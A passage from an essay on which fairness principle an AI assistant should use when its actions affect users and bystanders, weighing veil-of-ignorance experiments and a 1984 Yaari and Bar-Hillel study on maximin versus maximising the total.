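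Neither group claims that such evidence decides the moral question. Gates and colleagues doubt that decision-makers should automatically copy people's intuitions, but think it helps to know what people consider a good decision before programming machines to make one. Weidinger and colleagues make a more political argument. People in a diverse society disagree about values, so developers should use a fair procedure to choose principles rather than simply impose their own. The veil has some of the qualities such a procedure needs, because it removes the temptation to favour oneself and people often stand by the result when it stops benefiting them.

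This is a good reason to consult people, though it supports the procedure more than any particular result. If participants had chosen the largest harvest behind the veil and stood by it, the same argument would have favoured the sum. Popular acceptance is also useful whether or not the rule is right, because an assistant needs the cooperation of the people around it.

It is less clear whether judgements about enjoyment carry over to control. Gates and colleagues told participants how much each guest enjoyed each drink, on what looked like a common scale, so participants didn't have to decide whether one guest's 5 was worth as much as the other's. For control, that comparison is in dispute. The way a researcher presents control could also affect the answer. Policy 1's lead over Policy 2 in the office looks small in bits but large when options are added up, and people who care about totals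 might find the larger lead much harder to ignore. The experiments on judgements of power also found that people don't judge power by the number of options alone.

In a study by Menahem Yaari and Maya Bar-Hillel (1984), people's choices depended heavily on how a benefit was described. When participants divided fruit between people who needed a vitamin to stay healthy, 82% chose maximin's division. When the recipients merely had different tastes, 28% chose maximin's division and 35% chose the largest total. Being able to call a nurse is much closer to a need than being able to choose a meeting room, so people might well want maximin on a hospital ward and something closer to the sum in an office.

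The experiments also leave out much of what separates a user from a bystander. The two guests have equal standing, and no harvester owns the assistant. Weidinger and colleagues list ownership among the factors that future studies should add. The guests also lost nothing, since every drink gave both of them some enjoyment. Gates and colleagues expect people to choose differently when an option makes somebody worse off, as Policy 1 does to the colleague. A more direct test would show participants the four office policies and what each person has when the assistant is idle, and tell only some participants that the assistant belongs to the manager.
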